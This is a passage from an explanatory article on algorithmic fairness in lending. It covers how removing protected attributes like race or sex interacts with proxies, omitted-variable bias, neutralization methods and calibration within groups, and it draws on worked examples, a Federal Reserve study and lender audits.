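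The test identified proxies in real data. In the Adult dataset, the value "United-States" for native country had higher mutual information with being Asian or a Pacific Islander than "China", "India" or "Vietnam" did, although only the latter three are useful proxies for that group. In California census data from 2018, the test flagged education as a proxy for "some other race", a census category covering 11.7% of people. Their share among people without a high-school diploma was at least 29%, just above the threshold of 28%. Sharma set B at 3 for this example. With B at 19, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed easily, so the result depends heavily on a number each lender chooses.

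Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. These include a way to adjust a flagged feature instead of deleting it. The test's main limitation, which he acknowledges, is that it examines one feature at a time. In the majority-vote example, each of the 101 features has a Bayes factor of only 1.5 and would pass at either of his settings, but together they identify the group 98% of the time.

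### Three meanings of "proxy"

Lawyers, lenders and computer scientists disagree about whether a given feature is a proxy partly because they use the word differently.

Ceccon and colleagues use "proxy" for any feature that correlates with a protected attribute. This is the broadest sense of the term and the easiest to test, since it doesn't depend on whether borrowers default.

A narrower sense covers features that predict default only because they track the attribute. Upstart's *Detecting and eliminating proxies in underwriting models* defines a proxy as a variable whose predictive power comes mostly from its correlation with a protected attribute and not from "a valid credit characteristic". Its example is first names. James and Mary were popular in the 1950s, Michael and Jessica in the 1990s. If older people default more often, a model will score James and Mary lower, though their names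 have nothing to do with repayment. (Upstart's assumption about age is the opposite of what Montgomery Ward's figures showed Congress in 1975, but the logic works in either direction.)

To detect proxies for protected attributes, Upstart measures how well a variable predicts default or early repayment among all applicants, and then again within each demographic group. Suppose that 10% of older borrowers and 6% of younger ones default, regardless of their first names, and that 80% of people named James or Mary are older, compared with 20% of those named Michael or Jessica. The default rates are then 9.2% for James and Mary and 6.8% for Michael and Jessica. This 2.4-point gap comes entirely from age, so it disappears within each age group.

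Under Prince and Schwarcz's stricter standard, a neutral practice is proxy discrimination if its usefulness comes "at least in part" from the harm it does to a protected group. Intent is not required, but a bad outcome for the group is not enough on its own. They imagine a life insurer whose model assigns higher premiums to members of a Facebook group that campaigns for African Americans' access to genetic tests for cancer risk. Membership would be a proxy for genetic risk, because it would stop predicting claims once the model included genetic data. It would probably not be a proxy for race in their sense, even though most of the people paying more would be black, because it would predict claims just as well if the model included race.

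In the narrowest sense, a proxy is a feature that someone chose in order to discriminate. The classic case is redlining, in which financial firms refused to serve neighborhoods that were mainly black. According to Prince and Schwarcz, redlining was useful to these firms because it let them discriminate covertly. Studies of insurance redlining found that it did not accurately reflect the risk in those areas. The 2026 commentary on Regulation B names only this kind of proxy as unlawful.

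ZIP code is a proxy in the broad sense wherever neighborhoods are segregated, but whether it is one in the narrower sense depends on why it predicts default. Suppose borrowers in one set of ZIP codes default 9.5% of the time and borrowers elsewhere 5.5%, a gap of 4 points, and that within each racial group the gap is 3 points, perhaps because a large local employer has closed. Race then accounts for a quarter of the ZIP code's predictive power. That makes ZIP code a proxy under Prince and Schwarcz's definition but not under Upstart's, which requires most of the predictive power to come from race.

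Testing this is harder than the example suggests. Upstart does not collect its applicants' race, but estimates it from surname and address using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Sharma warns that his correction for errors in such estimates fails when the feature being tested is also an input to BISG, as ZIP code is. Upstart's comparison within groups would presumably have a similar problem. For lenders without data on race, the test is therefore least reliable for ZIP code, the most notorious proxy.

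Income differs between racial groups and between men and women, so it too is a proxy in the broad sense. But people with little money to spare have more trouble making payments whatever their race or sex, so income should keep most of its predictive power within every group. Few people would call it a proxy in the narrower senses, unless a lender tried to keep a group out by demanding far more income than a loan required.

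The college an applicant attended may predict future earnings within every group, which is a legitimate reason to use it. But a model with a separate weight for each college would have one for every women's college, which nearly identifies an applicant's sex, and one for every historically black college, which strongly suggests their race. Few applicants attended any one of these colleges, so each would barely affect correlation or mutual information, but Sharma's test should detect them. A lender could avoid much of this problem by replacing the college's name with its graduates' average earnings, although those will also differ by race and sex.

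A lender that deleted every feature correlated with a protected attribute would have few left. Upstart points out that even traditional credit scores correlate with demographic attributes, and length of credit history necessarily correlates with age. The lender would also have no obvious cutoff below which to ignore a correlation, because in a file of a million applicants even a correlation of 0.002 is distinguishable from chance.

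If the remaining features together carried no information about group membership, the model's predictions would have the same distribution, and therefore the same average, in every group. If one group defaults at 12% and the other at 6%, that average must be wrong for at least one of them. When default rates differ between groups, features that predict default accurately will also reveal something about group membership, so a lender has to decide which correlations with membership are acceptable instead of trying to eliminate them all.

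### What happened when researchers removed the attribute

Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020), in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, tested unawareness on the Adult dataset. The task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, which they treated as a stand-in for credit scoring. In the data, women were 36% as likely as men to have high incomes. Models that received sex along with the other inputs widened this gap.

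The researchers then removed sex and refitted three kinds of model: logistic regression, which adds up weighted features much as a scorecard does; a decision tree; and gradient boosting, which combines many small trees. Accuracy and the ratio between women's and men's predicted success stayed almost the same. Training on equal numbers of men and women had not helped either. In another experiment, they kept sex as an input but gave each person the better of two predictions, one as a man and one as a woman. No applicant could then have got a better result by being of the other sex, but the gap between men and women hardly changed.

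Besse and colleagues think it very likely that the models reconstructed sex from other variables, but there is another possible explanation. Women in the data may differ from men in hours worked, occupation and other things that predict income within each sex. In that case, sex adds little once a model has the other features, so removing it changes little even if the model doesn't reconstruct it. The experiment does not separate these explanations, and both may be partly right. Under either one, deleting the column does little to help a lender narrow a gap. The test used a single dataset about income in the 1990s, so it does not show how large the effect would be for loan defaults.

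*Predictably Unequal?* (Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, 2022) uses US mortgage data to compare default predictions from traditional statistical models with those from machine learning. It finds that Black and Hispanic borrowers would be less likely than others to gain if lenders switched to machine learning. In a simple model of a competitive mortgage market, the switch widened differences in interest rates both between and within racial groups.

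They considered two possible causes of the widening. The newer models might have been better at inferring race from the other features, which the researchers call triangulation. Or the models might have been more flexible, and so better at fitting complicated relationships between the features and default. Most of the widening came from flexibility.

It may seem odd that flexibility alone could hurt one group more than another, but a small invented example shows how. Borrowers fall into three bands by the size of their debts, with default risks of 2%, 3% and 10%. These risks are the same in both groups, so race would add nothing to a model that knew the bands. The groups are of equal size but have different mixes of borrowers:

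| | Low debt | Medium debt | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of group A | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Share of group B | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Straight-line model's prediction | 0.8% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Flexible model's prediction | 2% | 3% | 10% |

An older model that can only fit a straight line overstates the risk of the middle band and understates the risk of the other two. By coincidence, its average prediction is 4.8% for both groups. A flexible model predicts the risk of every band correctly. Group A's average falls to 4.2% and group B's rises to 5.4%, because the older model had understated the risk of more borrowers in group B than in group A. This gap appears even though no feature predicts race better than before.

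If most of the effect in mortgages works like this, looking for proxies will not undo it. But the finding covers only the additional disparity that comes with better prediction, not how much the traditional models already relied on features that stand in for race. It also may not apply to lenders that use shopping or browsing data, which make it easier to infer who somebody is.

### Credit decisions from text

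Unawareness is harder to define for language models. A conventional model has a list of inputs to check, but if a lender gives a language model an applicant's letter explaining a missed payment, the input is everything in the letter, which may include a name, a church, a home town or a way of writing. Sharma cites an argument by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness, partly because they can infer group membership from what people write.

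In experiments by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, language models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English on the basis of dialect alone. Kritee Kondapally and colleagues later found that this kind of bias grew when a model compared texts in different dialects side by side, roughly as a lender might when ranking applicants. These situations were hypothetical, and researchers are only beginning to study language models in actual lending.

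There is reason to expect language models to behave differently from ordinary credit models. A model fitted to a lender's own records gives weight to a name or neighborhood only to the extent that it predicted default among past borrowers. A language model has also learned associations from a vast amount of other text, so it may give applicants lower scores for writing in a certain dialect, even if that dialect has no connection with repayment in the lender's records or anywhere else.

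Deleting names and addresses from the text would leave the dialect in place. Sharma suggests using a classifier to estimate how strongly each text reveals the applicant's group, and rewriting the texts it flags, for example in standard English. But a rewritten explanation of a missed payment may not mean quite what the applicant wrote, and researchers have done little so far to check how faithful such rewriting is.

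## How removal changes the weight of correlated features

When developers train a credit model without an attribute that helps predict default, the weights of features correlated with that attribute change to pick up part of its effect. Statisticians call this change omitted-variable bias. A single correlated feature is enough to cause it, even one that reveals too little to identify anyone's group.

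### The extra weight

Suppose that default risk depends on an ordinary feature x and on group membership a, which is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else:

risk = α + βx + γa.

With enough data, an aware model recovers β, the difference that x makes among people in the same group. A blind model fits a line to x alone. The slope of that line is Cov(x, y)/Var(x), the covariance of x with the outcome y divided by the variance of x. Putting the true formula in place of y gives

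blind weight on x = β + γ · Cov(x, a)/Var(x) = β + γδ,

where δ is the slope from regressing a on x. If x is a yes/no feature, δ is the difference in the group's share between people who have the feature and people who don't.

The extra term γδ is zero only if group membership makes no difference to risk once x is known, or if x and a are uncorrelated. Collecting more data does not shrink it. *omitted variable bias* (2015), a short note with the same derivation, uses wages as its example. Prejudice lowers black workers' pay, and black workers have less education on average. A model without race therefore overstates how much a year of education is worth, and its recommended pay for people with little schooling is even lower.

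In a lending example, a lender has equal numbers of applicants from two groups. 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 rent their homes. A homeowner in group 0 has a 5% default risk. Renting adds 2 percentage points to that risk, and belonging to group 1 adds 4. Group 1 makes up 80% of renters and 20% of owners, so δ is 0.6 and the blind model's weight on renting is 2 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.4 points. The model predicts a default risk of 5 + 4 × 0.2 = 5.8% for owners and 10.2% for renters.

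The table compares these scores with the true risks, which an aware model would predict exactly. The last column gives the scores when the lender trains a model with group membership and then scores everyone using the average value of a, 0.5.

| Applicants | Share of all applicants | True risk (aware model) | Blind model | Trained with a, scored at its average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 owners | 40% | 5% | 5.8% | 7% |
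| Group 0 renters | 10% | 7% | 10.2% | 9% |
| Group 1 owners | 10% | 9% | 5.8% | 7% |
| Group 1 renters | 40% | 11% | 10.2% | 9% |
| Gap between group averages | | 5.2 points | 2.64 points | 1.2 points |

The blind model scores everyone in group 0 too high and everyone in group 1 too low, but the large errors are for people who are unusual for their group. Renters in group 0 get a score 3.2 percentage points above their true risk because most other renters belong to group 1. Owners in group 1 get a score 3.2 points below their true risk. If the lender uses the blind model and approves applicants who score below 10%, it rejects group 0 renters even though their true risk is 7%.

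According to the note on wages, removing a protected attribute is likely to amplify discrimination. Whether it does so here depends on what the blind model is compared with. Its gap is half that of an aware model, so group 1 as a whole is better off when the attribute is removed. But renting by itself accounts for a gap of only 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 points, and the blind model's gap is more than twice as large.

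The size of the difference follows a simple rule. If Δ is the difference between the groups' average values of x, and ρ is the correlation between x and a, then

gap in the blind model = βΔ + γρ².

Here ρ² is 0.36, so the blind model still reproduces 36% of the 4-point group difference, or 1.44 points, through renting. With several features, the share of variation in group membership that they jointly explain replaces ρ². As that share approaches 1, the blind model's gap approaches the aware model's, which is the extreme case of redundant encoding.

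Omitted-variable bias can also shrink a weight or reverse its sign. If 20% of group 1 and 80% of group 0 rented, δ would be −0.6 and the blind model's weight on renting would be 2 − 2.4 = −0.4 points. Renting would then lower an applicant's predicted risk, although renters are riskier than owners in both groups.

### The red-car example

In the renting example, one group defaults more often. Kusner and colleagues showed that blindness can introduce unfairness even without such a difference, using an example from car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of a certain racial group also tend to drive red cars, but they are no more aggressive than other people and have no more accidents. The insurer can see a car's color but not its driver's aggressiveness. If it sets prices by color alone, it charges the group more because its members tend to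 prefer red cars.

Kusner and colleagues work this out for a linear model in which color is a scale instead of a yes/no feature. For example, suppose a car's redness X equals the driver's aggressiveness U plus group membership A, which is 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Accident risk rises one for one with U, which is independent of A and has a variance of 0.75. The groups are the same size, so A has a variance of 0.25. A model that receives both X and A predicts X − A, which equals U, so its average prediction is the same for both groups. A blind model, which receives only X, gives it a weight of 0.75/(0.75 + 0.25) = 0.75, so it scores members 0.75 points higher on average.

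The formula from the renting example gives the same answer, with β = 1, γ = −1 and δ = 0.25. The negative γ means that, among drivers of equally red cars, members of the group are safer than other drivers, because taste explains part of their choice of color. The insurer needs to know a driver's group to interpret the color correctly.

Kusner and colleagues judge both models by "counterfactual fairness", which requires that a person's prediction would be the same if they had belonged to another group and everything that membership causes had changed accordingly. If a driver from the group had not belonged to it, they would have had a less red car but been equally aggressive. The aware model's prediction would stay the same, while the blind model's would fall. But this result depends on the assumed causes. If the car's redness also affected the outcome directly, the aware regression would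 fail the test too.

### Training with the attribute and neutralizing it

One remedy is to include the protected attribute when training the model, then prevent it from affecting anyone's score. Pope and Sydnor (2011) proposed such a method in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*. According to *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin, 2024), a developer first estimates a regression with all the features and the protected attribute, so that the other features do not gain predictive power from their correlation with the attribute. The developer then makes individual forecasts using only the weights on the other features. The note on wages recommends the same approach, either dropping the race term after training or replacing it with a constant.

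In an additive formula, changing the constant used for a shifts every score by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same. But the shift can change which applicants meet a lender's fixed cutoff. In the renting example, scoring every applicant as a member of group 0 would give an average predicted risk of 6%, below the true average of 8%. Using the average value of a keeps the average prediction at 8%.

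A blind model, as explained earlier, in effect averages the aware model's predictions f(x, a) according to how likely the applicant is to belong to each group. Neutralizing replaces those individual weights with each group's share of all applicants:

neutralized prediction = Σ f(x, a) · P(A = a).

An applicant's features then no longer affect her score by serving as proxies for her group. For a renter, the blind average is 0.2 × 7% + 0.8 × 11% = 10.2%, and the neutralized average is 0.5 × 7% + 0.5 × 11% = 9%.

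Neutralizing makes the predictions less accurate. Renters in the example get a score of 9% but default at 10.2%, and owners get 7% but default at 5.8%. A lender that breaks even at a 10% default rate would approve every renter and lose a little money on them overall. The typical error (the root mean square difference from true risk) rises from 1.6 percentage points in the blind model to 2. If the lender instead dropped renting as a suspected proxy and scored everyone at 8%, the error would be 2.7 points. When Pope and Sydnor say that their method maintains accuracy, they mean compared with banning contentious variables such as ZIP codes and credit scores. They illustrated the method with data from Worker Profiling and Reemployment Services, a US program that uses predictions to direct unemployed people to job-search help, so their results do not show how much accuracy a lender would lose.

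Some lawyers also support the method. Prince and Schwarcz list models that isolate the predictive power of "non-suspect variables" among possible responses to proxy discrimination. *Stretching Human Laws* (2022) calls the approach "partial blinding" and defends it for employment decisions as a middle course between ignoring race and using it in every decision. Whether US credit law allows it is a separate question.

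Neutralizing widens the gap in the red-car example. The aware model's weight on redness is 1, so a model that uses this weight and treats everyone's race as the same scores the group a full point higher on average, compared with 0.75 points for the blind model. Kusner and colleagues show that no choice of weight would work, because any prediction that varies with color alone changes when a person's group changes. Their fair model needs each driver's actual race to make a prediction. Neutralizing therefore suits features that gain extra weight because risk really differs between groups, but it can widen the gap when features mean different things in different groups.

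### Objections from flexible models

The remedy assumes that training produces a reliable estimate of the attribute's own weight. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, tested this assumption with the lasso, a form of regression that penalizes large weights and sets many to zero. "Orthogonalizing" is her term for using race or sex in training, then giving everyone the same value for it. In predictions of default based on US mortgage data and German credit data, the lasso selected the protected attribute in some models but not others, and the weight it assigned varied. Once she gave everyone the same value, these differences between models led to meaningful differences in outcomes and in the disparities between groups.

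In the renting example, if a lasso dropped group membership and kept renting, neutralizing would leave the gap at 2.64 points. If it dropped renting and kept group membership, neutralizing would give everyone 8% and the gap would disappear. When a lender has hundreds of overlapping features, many different selections can predict default almost equally well, and nothing in the algorithm favors the one that separates race from the other features. *Challenges to eliminating protected characteristics from credit decisions*, a conference abstract on the same experiment, reports that even small amounts of noise changed which variables the lasso selected. It also argues that, because developers build these algorithms to predict, it is a mistake to read their weights as estimates of how race or income affects default.

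US mortgage disclosure data records applications but not defaults. In earlier work, which she describes in *The Input Fallacy* (2022), Gillis simulated defaults using a model of which applications lenders had rejected, adjusted to match published default rates. Her results may therefore misstate the size of real disparities. The instability is more believable because it comes mainly from correlations among the inputs, though a large lender's data would probably reduce it. Gillis concludes that regulators should test the prices and decisions an algorithm produces instead of policing its inputs.

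Altenburger and Ho (2019), in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, found that Pope and Sydnor's method also has limits when groups have very different features, because the model must then extrapolate. They studied the use of consumer data to target restaurant inspections, which can disproportionately harm Asian establishments. If almost nobody in group 0 rented, a lender would have little evidence about how group 0 renters repay, yet the neutralized score would give their predicted risk half the weight. Altenburger and Ho found that common machine-learning techniques make this problem worse.

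Flexible models may also have no single weight to keep. Suppose renting adds 1 point of risk in group 0 and 3 points in group 1. The weight on renting then depends on which group everyone is scored as belonging to. Entering 0.5 for group membership does not average the two effects in a decision tree, because the tree sends each applicant down one branch or the other. A developer can instead score every applicant once as a member of each group and average the results, as in the formula for the neutralized prediction. That works for any kind of model, but it does not fix unstable selection or a lack of data. *Impartial Predictive Modeling* proposes a broader framework for making predictions impartial with respect to sensitive characteristics, which is meant to cover arbitrary models.

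Hurlin and colleagues provide some evidence that neutralizing can work in credit models, although they apply it to ordinary features. They tested models of retail borrowers for differences between men and women. Without gender as an input, most of the models passed their statistical tests of fairness, but some highly non-linear ones failed, and the settings that control how an algorithm learns strongly affected the results. Giving every applicant the same value for one well-chosen feature, without retraining, could make a failing model pass while preserving its overall accuracy. Some of the features responsible were only weakly correlated with gender, so a lender looking for strong proxies could have missed them.

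### The Federal Reserve's test of US credit scores

Credit bureaus do not record race, so researchers can rarely check how much omitted-variable bias affects real scores. Avery, Brevoort and Canner did so in a 2010 Federal Reserve study, which they published in 2012 as *Does Credit Scoring Produce a Disparate Impact?* They started with the sample that Hardt and colleagues later used, which contains credit records from June 2003 and December 2004. They added race, sex and age, mainly from Social Security records, and did most of their analysis on the 232,467 people who had two commercial credit scores.

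The formulas behind commercial scores are secret, so the researchers built their own by imitating industry practice. An algorithm chose from 312 features of people's credit records to predict who would fall at least 90 days behind on an account within 18 months. It produced separate scorecards for people with few accounts, people with serious past problems and people with clean records, each using nine or ten features. The researchers then converted the results to a 0 to 100 scale based on each person's rank. For most demographic groups, the average score was within about 2 points of the commercial average.

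The researchers then refitted the weights so that features could not stand in for a protected attribute. For race, they did this in two ways. In one version, they fitted the model to white people only. In the other, they fitted it to everyone with race included, then scored all applicants as though they belonged to the same group, which is the train-then-neutralize method. They did much the same for sex and age. If some of a feature's weight had come from its correlation with a protected attribute, the weight should change, and so should the scores of the people it affected.

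| Group | Average score in the blind model | Change after refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Non-Hispanic white | 54.2 | +0.13 to +0.15 |
| Black | 25.7 | +0.07 to +0.10 |
| Hispanic | 37.9 | +0.12 to +0.15 |
| Men | 49.2 | −0.05 to +0.06 |
| Women | 50.2 | −0.04 to +0.01 |
| Under 30 | 32.4 | −0.45 to −0.34 |
| 62 and over | 67.7 | +1.21 to +1.39 |

For race, the changes were negligible. They were still small when the researchers let the algorithm choose its features from scratch, and no feature seemed to be missing from the original model because of a correlation with race. For sex, the scores also barely changed. One feature, the number of times a person had applied for credit, appeared on the scorecard for people with past credit problems in every sex-neutral version but not in the original. Avery and colleagues thought this feature might have some disparate impact, but including it made little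 difference to men's or women's average scores.

Avery and colleagues did find an effect for age, which is much more strongly correlated with some credit features than race is. They traced it to the average age of a person's accounts, on the scorecard for people with clean records. In the blind model, the account age typical of people over 62 was worth 0.72 more in the formula than the one typical of people under 30. In the age-neutral versions, the difference was about 0.97. Leaving out age therefore weakened the feature's effect, as in the renting example when γ and δ have opposite signs. The researchers explain that a long credit history predicts reliability better among people of the same age than among people of different ages.

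They concluded that the blind model scored older people slightly too low and younger people slightly too high, judged against an age-neutral model, not against how often each age group actually defaults. They would have preferred developers to estimate weights with age included, but considered this impractical because most did not have the data. Banning the feature would have reduced accuracy too much. They recommended doing nothing because the effect was small and the people whose scores it lowered mostly had high scores.

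Recent immigrants have short US credit histories, so they gained from the feature's reduced weight. Refitting the model with age controlled lowered their average score by 0.6 to 0.7 points. Yet earlier Federal Reserve research had found that foreign-born people tend to repay better than others with the same scores. They resemble the drivers in the red-car example, because a short US record may reflect when they arrived more than how they handle debt. Adding their credit records from abroad would help them more than adjusting the weight.

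The study is good evidence that omitted-variable bias by race was very small in traditional credit scores of the early 2000s. It does not cover models that use shopping or browsing data, or the complex interactions that machine learning can find. Its sample was also smaller than those of commercial developers, and its main analysis left out people with too little credit history to receive a score.

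Avery and colleagues use "disparate impact" more narrowly than the law does, only for features that predict default by standing in for group membership. By this definition, almost none of the 28-point gap between the average scores of black and white people is disparate impact, because the features behind it still predict default when only white people are considered.

This test cannot address Rice and Swesnik's (2014) objection to credit scores. They trace today's scoring systems to housing discrimination and the "dual credit market" it created, in which government policy and private lenders kept communities of color out of mainstream credit. They argue that many scores measure how risky a person's loans and surroundings are, as well as how risky the person is. For example, the Federal Reserve model's scorecard for people with past problems deducts points for open installment loans from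 personal finance companies. If such loans predict default equally well for white and black borrowers, the feature's weight is free of omitted-variable bias, but it still lowers the scores of people who had nowhere else to borrow.

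## Why one score for everyone can misjudge a group's risk

The Federal Reserve's refitting exercise compared one set of credit scores with another. Whether people with a given score default as often as the score predicts is a separate question. A blind model can mispredict the default rate of a whole group even if removing the protected attribute has not changed any feature's weight.

### Calibration within groups

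A model is calibrated if, of the people it puts at 10% risk, about 10% default. It is calibrated within groups if that also holds for men and women separately, or for people of each race:

P(Y = 1 | score = s, A = a) = s, for every score s and group a.

A lender might have 1,000 applicants with identical features. The 700 men default at 12% and the 300 women at 8%. A model that doesn't use sex has to give them all the same score, and the most accurate one is 0.7 × 12% + 0.3 × 8% = 10.8%. That matches the overall default rate, but it is 2.8 percentage points too high for the women and 1.2 points too low for the men. If the lender's cutoff is 10%, it rejects everyone, including 300 women it would accept if their scores were accurate.

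Rejecting everyone also hurts the lender. Suppose its cutoff is 10% because it earns $100 on a repaid loan and loses $900 on a default. It would make an average of $20 on each loan to a woman and lose an average of $20 on each loan to a man. Rejecting everyone forgoes the $6,000 it could have made by lending only to the women, but approving everyone would be worse, with a loss of $8,000.

The error for each group is the difference in risk (4 points) multiplied by the other group's share of applicants, so the smaller group gets the less accurate score. If 700 of the 1,000 applicants were women, the blind score would be 9.2% and the lender would approve everyone, including men, who default at 12%.

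Proxies do not cause this error and can reduce it by moving scores closer to each group's true risk. Training the model with sex and then scoring everyone as the same sex does not help, because men and women whose other features match still get the same score.

In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) measure miscalibration at a given score as the difference between the groups' actual outcomes, which is 4 points here. They say this matters because decisions based on the score are less justified for one group than for the other, and because anyone who can see a person's group has an incentive to use that information. A loan officer who noticed that women with a score of 10.8% repaid more often than men with the same score would have a financial reason to treat applicants differently by sex.

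Calibration within groups is only a minimum standard. A model that gave every man the average risk for men, and every woman the average for women, would meet it, but its scores would not help the lender predict which men or which women will repay.

### Features that mean different things for men and women

A blind model can also misjudge risk when a feature predicts default in one group but not in the other. Suppose men who list a single bank reference default more often than men who list several, while for women the number of references makes no difference. Suppose also that each row of the table represents the same number of applicants.

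| Applicants | True risk | Blind model | Points-based model with sex added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, several references | 8% | 8% | 9.5% |
| Men, one reference | 14% | 11% | 12.5% |
| Women, several references | 8% | 8% | 6.5% |
| Women, one reference | 8% | 11% | 9.5% |

The blind model adds 3 points to a woman's predicted risk for a fact that is unrelated to her risk. Adding sex to an ordinary scorecard corrects the average for each sex, but the scorecard still gives the reference the same weight for everyone, so each of the four scores is off by 1.5 points. To get all four right, a developer needs separate scorecards for men and women, or a model in which the weight of one feature can depend on another.

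Chandler and Ewert, two professors at Georgia State University, made this argument in a 1976 working paper, which the 1981 law note *Equal Credit Opportunity Act* quotes. Lenders were then adapting their scorecards to the new ban on considering an applicant's sex. Chandler and Ewert wrote that if men usually handled a household's money, having only one or two bank references might be a bad sign in a man, while even one might be a good sign in a woman. Because most applicants were men, weights fitted to everyone together tended to be "male dominated".

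The data came from a scoring system for a major bank. Among people with low incomes, 40% of the women's accounts and 51% of the men's had gone bad. Among homeowners, the figures were 11% and 26%. The sample was built so that half the accounts were bad, so these figures are not default rates. But if the sampling depended only on whether an account was good or bad, it did not distort the ratio of women's odds of a bad account to men's. That ratio was about 0.64 for people with low incomes and 0.35 for homeowners, so adding a fixed number of points to women's scores would not have captured the difference. Low income described 59% of the women and 24% of the men, so a penalty for it fell mostly on women, for whom it was a weaker sign of a bad account.

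The figures are half a century old, which is one reason not to apply them to lending today. Another is that women may have had to pass a stricter test than men to get an account. Witnesses had told the Senate that lenders demanded higher salaries, fewer debts and steadier jobs from women, which could by itself explain why women with accounts repaid better than men with the same income.

### An audit of an online lender

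*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) tests for miscalibration at a large US online platform that automatically approves and prices unsecured personal loans. Its main dataset covers 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, with each borrower's monthly repayments and every feature in the platform's risk model. The platform had estimated borrowers' race and sex, mainly from their names.

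Researchers often test for discrimination by checking whether race still affects prices after they adjust for applicants' other characteristics. This test cannot work for a model that does not use race. If the researchers adjust for every feature the model uses, they will find no effect of race, however badly the model misjudges a group's risk.

Coots and colleagues compared the lender's profits instead, a test that the economist Gary Becker first proposed. Suppose the lender makes one-year loans to the 1,000 applicants with identical features, gets nothing back when a borrower defaults and wants to earn 8% on average. It needs an interest rate r for which (1 − p)(1 + r) = 1.08, where p is the default risk. With accurate scores, it charges the women 17.4% and the men 22.7%, and earns 8% on both. With the blind score of 10.8%, it charges everybody 21.1% and earns 11.4% on the women and 6.5%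 on the men. A higher return on one group is therefore a sign that the lender has overcharged that group for its risk.

Default rates cannot show this, since they are 8% and 12% under both sets of prices. Default rates can also differ between groups when the lender makes no mistakes. If the lender knows everyone's risk exactly and approves all applicants whose risk is below 10%, a group with many members at 9% will default more often than one with many at 3%, though both faced the same standard.

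The audit measured profit as the annualized internal rate of return, the discount rate at which a group's repayments are worth exactly what the group borrowed.

| Borrowers | Default rate | Average interest rate (APR) | Lender's annual return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 10.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Hispanic | 12.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Asian | 10.6% | 19.1% | 8.3% to 8.8% |
| Black | 13.4% | 20.2% | 7.7% |
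| Men | 11.8% | 19.7% | 8.3% |
| Women | 10.5% | 19.6% | 9.1% |

Men and women paid almost the same interest, although men defaulted more often. Black and Hispanic borrowers also paid about the same, although Black borrowers defaulted more often. Pricing loans without using sex or race therefore cost women money and favored Black borrowers relative to their risk, though Black borrowers still paid 0.8 points more than white borrowers on average.

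Coots and colleagues considered two other explanations, but neither accounted for the gaps. The first was caution, since a lender may want a higher return on riskier loans. This lender did, but under its own targets, loans to Black borrowers and men should have earned more than loans to most other groups, which is the opposite of the observed pattern. The second was that Black borrowers and men were better at shopping around and accepting only good offers. But the gaps remained when the researchers used 2021–2023 applications to estimate what the lender would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the first loan they asked for.

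That left the risk model, but the platform would not share its risk scores, so the researchers trained their own blind model on the same features. It was well calibrated for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers and for men, but it underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's actual prices suggest that its own model made the same errors, because at any given interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women slightly less often than men.

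An aware model, which also received the estimates of race and sex, was well calibrated for every group but hardly better than the blind model at ranking borrowers by risk (AUC of 0.667 against 0.665). A lender that judged its model only by overall accuracy would have had almost no reason to check calibration by group.

The researchers also simulated a switch to the aware model, which Regulation B would not allow. Approval rates would fall by 3 percentage points for Black applicants and half a point for men. They would rise by about 1 point for the other racial groups and 1.5 points for women. Average interest rates would rise by 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 points for men, and would barely change for anyone else. Women's average rate would not fall, possibly because the additional women approved would be riskier than those who already qualified, which would offset lower rates for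 the rest.

The profit test covers only the loans a lender makes. Returns would have been equal across groups even if the platform had turned away qualified Black applicants at random, as long as it priced the others' loans correctly. Errors in the estimates of race and sex probably blur the differences between groups, so the true gaps may be larger. Loans from 2019 were in repayment during the pandemic, which may have hurt some groups' finances more than others'. The data come from a single lender, but Coots and colleagues cite other research with similar results, showing that credit scores overestimate women's risk among subprime borrowers and that business credit scores underestimate delinquency among minority owners.

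They suggest that the blind model may have gone wrong because groups differ in how much informal financial support they can call on, but they do not claim to know the reason.

### The same score, different repayment

Among Americans with the same credit score, the risk of falling behind on payments differs by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked the credit records of more than 25 million people to census and tax data. It compared people's 2016 VantageScore 4.0, a common credit score, with whether they fell at least 90 days behind on an account over the next four years. Among people with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell that far behind, compared with 52% of Hispanic, 47% of white and 39% of Asian people. If the score also used race to predict risk, the gap between the average scores of Black and white people would grow from about 100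 points to about 130.

Among people with the same score, risk differed by family background and home county as well as by race. At a score of 650, 54% of people whose parents were in the poorest fifth fell behind, compared with 43% of those whose parents were in the richest fifth. The gap between people from different home counties was about as large. A score built from credit records leaves out a good deal about people's backgrounds, and much of what it leaves out is not a protected attribute.

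It is hard to say what missing information would correct the score. Income accounted for only about 10% of the difference in repayment between Black and white people with the same score. Black 25-year-olds were 23% more likely to fall behind on payments than white 25-year-olds with the same score. The difference had shrunk by age 30, as their credit records filled up, but then stayed about the same for the rest of their lives.

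VantageScore's researchers had reported in 2022 that the score was not biased in this way. They did not have data on individuals' race, so they relied on the racial makeup of ZIP codes. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the use of ZIP codes.

In credit records from 2003 and 2004, Black people fell behind on payments more often than white people with the same score. Avery and colleagues used records from the same period and found that leaving out race barely changed the model's weights. Miscalibration and omitted-variable bias are therefore separate problems. If a group's risk differs from other people's by the same amount whatever its members' features are, and those features are unrelated to group membership, a model can weight every feature correctly and still give every member of the group the wrong score.

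Average credit scores are weak evidence of whether one score for everyone misjudges a group's risk. Men and women have nearly identical average scores in the national data, but they also paid nearly identical interest at the lender that Coots and colleagues audited.

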